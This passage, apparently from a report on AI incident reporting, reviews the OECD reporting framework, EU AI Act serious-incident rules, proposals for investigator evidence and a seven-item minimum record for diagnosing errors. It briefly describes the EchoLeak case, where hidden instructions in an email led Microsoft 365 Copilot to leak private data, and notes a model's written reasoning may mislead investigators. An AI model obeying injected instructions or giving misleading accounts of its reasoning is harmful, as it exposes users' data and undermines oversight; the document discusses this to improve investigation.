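Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to training data or conditions of use, and compare similar patients. This would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but as they acknowledge, the mix of patients can also change without the manufacturer noticing.

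### The OECD's reporting framework

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a common format for reports on AI incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks and reduced them to 29. Seven are mandatory:

- title
- description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to the incident
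- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- harm type

A report can omit the date, the name and version of the system, any link to the model or its training data, and the steps to reproduce the incident. It has no field for repeated runs or for similar cases that went well. The closest it has to a count of total uses is "breadth of deployment", which ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries.

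The third mandatory field records how the system is linked to the harm. The options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, failure to comply with the law, and "other". "Direct cause" covers any malfunction or erroneous output that was the main reason for the incident. If the triage model misses an emergency, a reporter could tick that box whether drift, a shortened message or a phone footer caused the miss.

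The framework suits its main purpose of letting governments compare harms across countries. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to want further guidelines, for instance to get information about causes from people with privileged access.

### Serious incidents under EU law

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, which according to DLA Piper (2025) include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death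 and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure.

As in the OECD's form, the causal link is between the system and the harm, so the provider doesn't need to know why the system went wrong before reporting. The Commission's draft guidance gives symptoms such as misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

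Two rules in Article 73 help with diagnosis. A provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. A company that retrained a faulty model and overwrote the old weights before telling the authorities could break this second rule.

These duties probably bind few providers yet, if any. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Mondaq's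 *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the article defining which systems are high-risk moved to the same dates, so it is hard to see whom Article 73 could cover until then.

General-purpose models that pose systemic risks have separate reporting arrangements. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models called for a "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one.

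### Fuller reports for AI agents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that some of the many proposals for better reporting conflict in their design and aims. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting information about incidents is not enough to learn from them. It distinguishes reconstructing a single incident from searching for patterns across many, and describes both as undeveloped in AI safety.

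Ezell and colleagues propose a way to reconstruct how an error happened, dividing possible causes into three groups. System factors include training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information an agent finds. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, interpret, decide or act, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

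They then match each group with the evidence needed to test it, and separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps |
| System | Exact model and system version, temperature, random seeds | Change logs, training details, code around the model |
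| Tools | Name, version, available actions | What the agent did with each tool, errors, the tool's state before and after |

Their main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal private information. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have recognized the attacker's instructions as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories fit both explanations. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences to tell which happened. The written reasoning might still mislead them, as it could have in the tests with hinted answers.

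Ezell and colleagues have not tested whether investigators with this evidence identify the right cause more often. Their list would let an investigator rerun the incident, but it leaves out similar cases that succeeded, which the investigator would also need to calculate an error rate or recognize a cluster.

### A minimum record

A record with seven items would let an engineer begin the tests that separate the explanations.

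| Item | Explanations it tests | How |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | New reliance, context-induced reliance | Run the same input with the earlier weights, then with the earlier prompt |
| Exact input and context | Serving fault, context-induced reliance | Compare the text the customer sent with the text the model received; rerun without stored memory |
| Settings | Serving fault | Compare the temperature or cut-off score with the intended value |
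| Results of repeated runs | Noise in the outputs | Count how often the same input fails |
| A matched input that does not fail | Reliance of any kind | Change one feature and check the verdict |
| Recent changes | Concept drift, serving fault, new reliance | List updates to the software, the weights and the company's definition of "urgent" |
| Number of similar cases that succeeded | Sampling luck, covariate shift | Calculate the error rate for each kind of message and compare it with earlier weeks |

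The original complaint from the customer who missed her flight contained none of the evidence about the cause. Her message had 30 lines, but the log shows that the model received only the first five. The weights and settings were the same as in the previous month, and a second run gives the same wrong verdict. When engineers give the model the full text, it marks the message as urgent. A software update went out two days before the error, and the model classified 37 of 50 other long messages correctly that week. This evidence strongly suggests a serving fault that causes errors when the urgent part of a message comes late.

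With an LLM, what engineers can conclude from the record depends on the number of runs. If an input fails in all 20 runs, its true failure rate is very probably above 86%, so random output is a poor explanation. If it fails once in 20, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the engineers need more runs.

One record can support a diagnosis of a serving fault or of reliance on a feature fairly well, but drift and sampling luck can be identified only across many messages.

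### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Messages often contain personal information, and Ezell and colleagues accept that this limits what companies can store and share. They recommend redacting the published report and keeping complete logs for a limited time, which a company can extend if an investigation begins. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days could be too short if a customer complains late. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

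Redacting a customer's details from an error report can also remove what caused the error. If engineers replace the details with invented ones, they should run the edited message to check that it still causes the error. If it doesn't, the model may have relied on something they removed, and only people with access to the original can continue the investigation.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to most of the seven items. A provider can identify its version with a code like OpenAI's system fingerprint, without revealing the weights or standing instructions. Investigators of a serious incident may need the instructions or even access to the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest providing these on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. The public would have to trust the investigators, and regulators may lack the expertise to investigate well. Publishing part of the data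 or regular summaries would make it somewhat easier for outsiders to check the investigators' work.

The amount of work depends mainly on who fills in the record. Software already has the version, settings, input and time, so it can save them automatically. Successes far outnumber failures, but a random sample of them is enough. If the triage company keeps one in every 100 successful messages, 50 saved messages represent about 5,000. Repeated runs and matched inputs take an engineer's time, so the company could reserve them for serious errors and a few examples from each cluster. A long compulsory form might also discourage people from reporting, so the OECD had good reason to make only seven fields mandatory.

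Most people who report an error can't know its cause. A customer knows that a reply came late, and a patient knows that a glucose reading looked wrong. When the maker of the glucose monitor tried to follow up on some reports, the users didn't answer or refused to troubleshoot. So the person reporting should only have to describe what happened and identify the case, for example with a conversation number, and the company can add the technical details. OpenAI already uses conversation numbers to find the logs behind users' feedback.

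The first report should not have to name a cause. A compulsory field for the cause would encourage guessing, and people who later counted the answers might mistake those guesses for findings. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer, and a later report can replace it.
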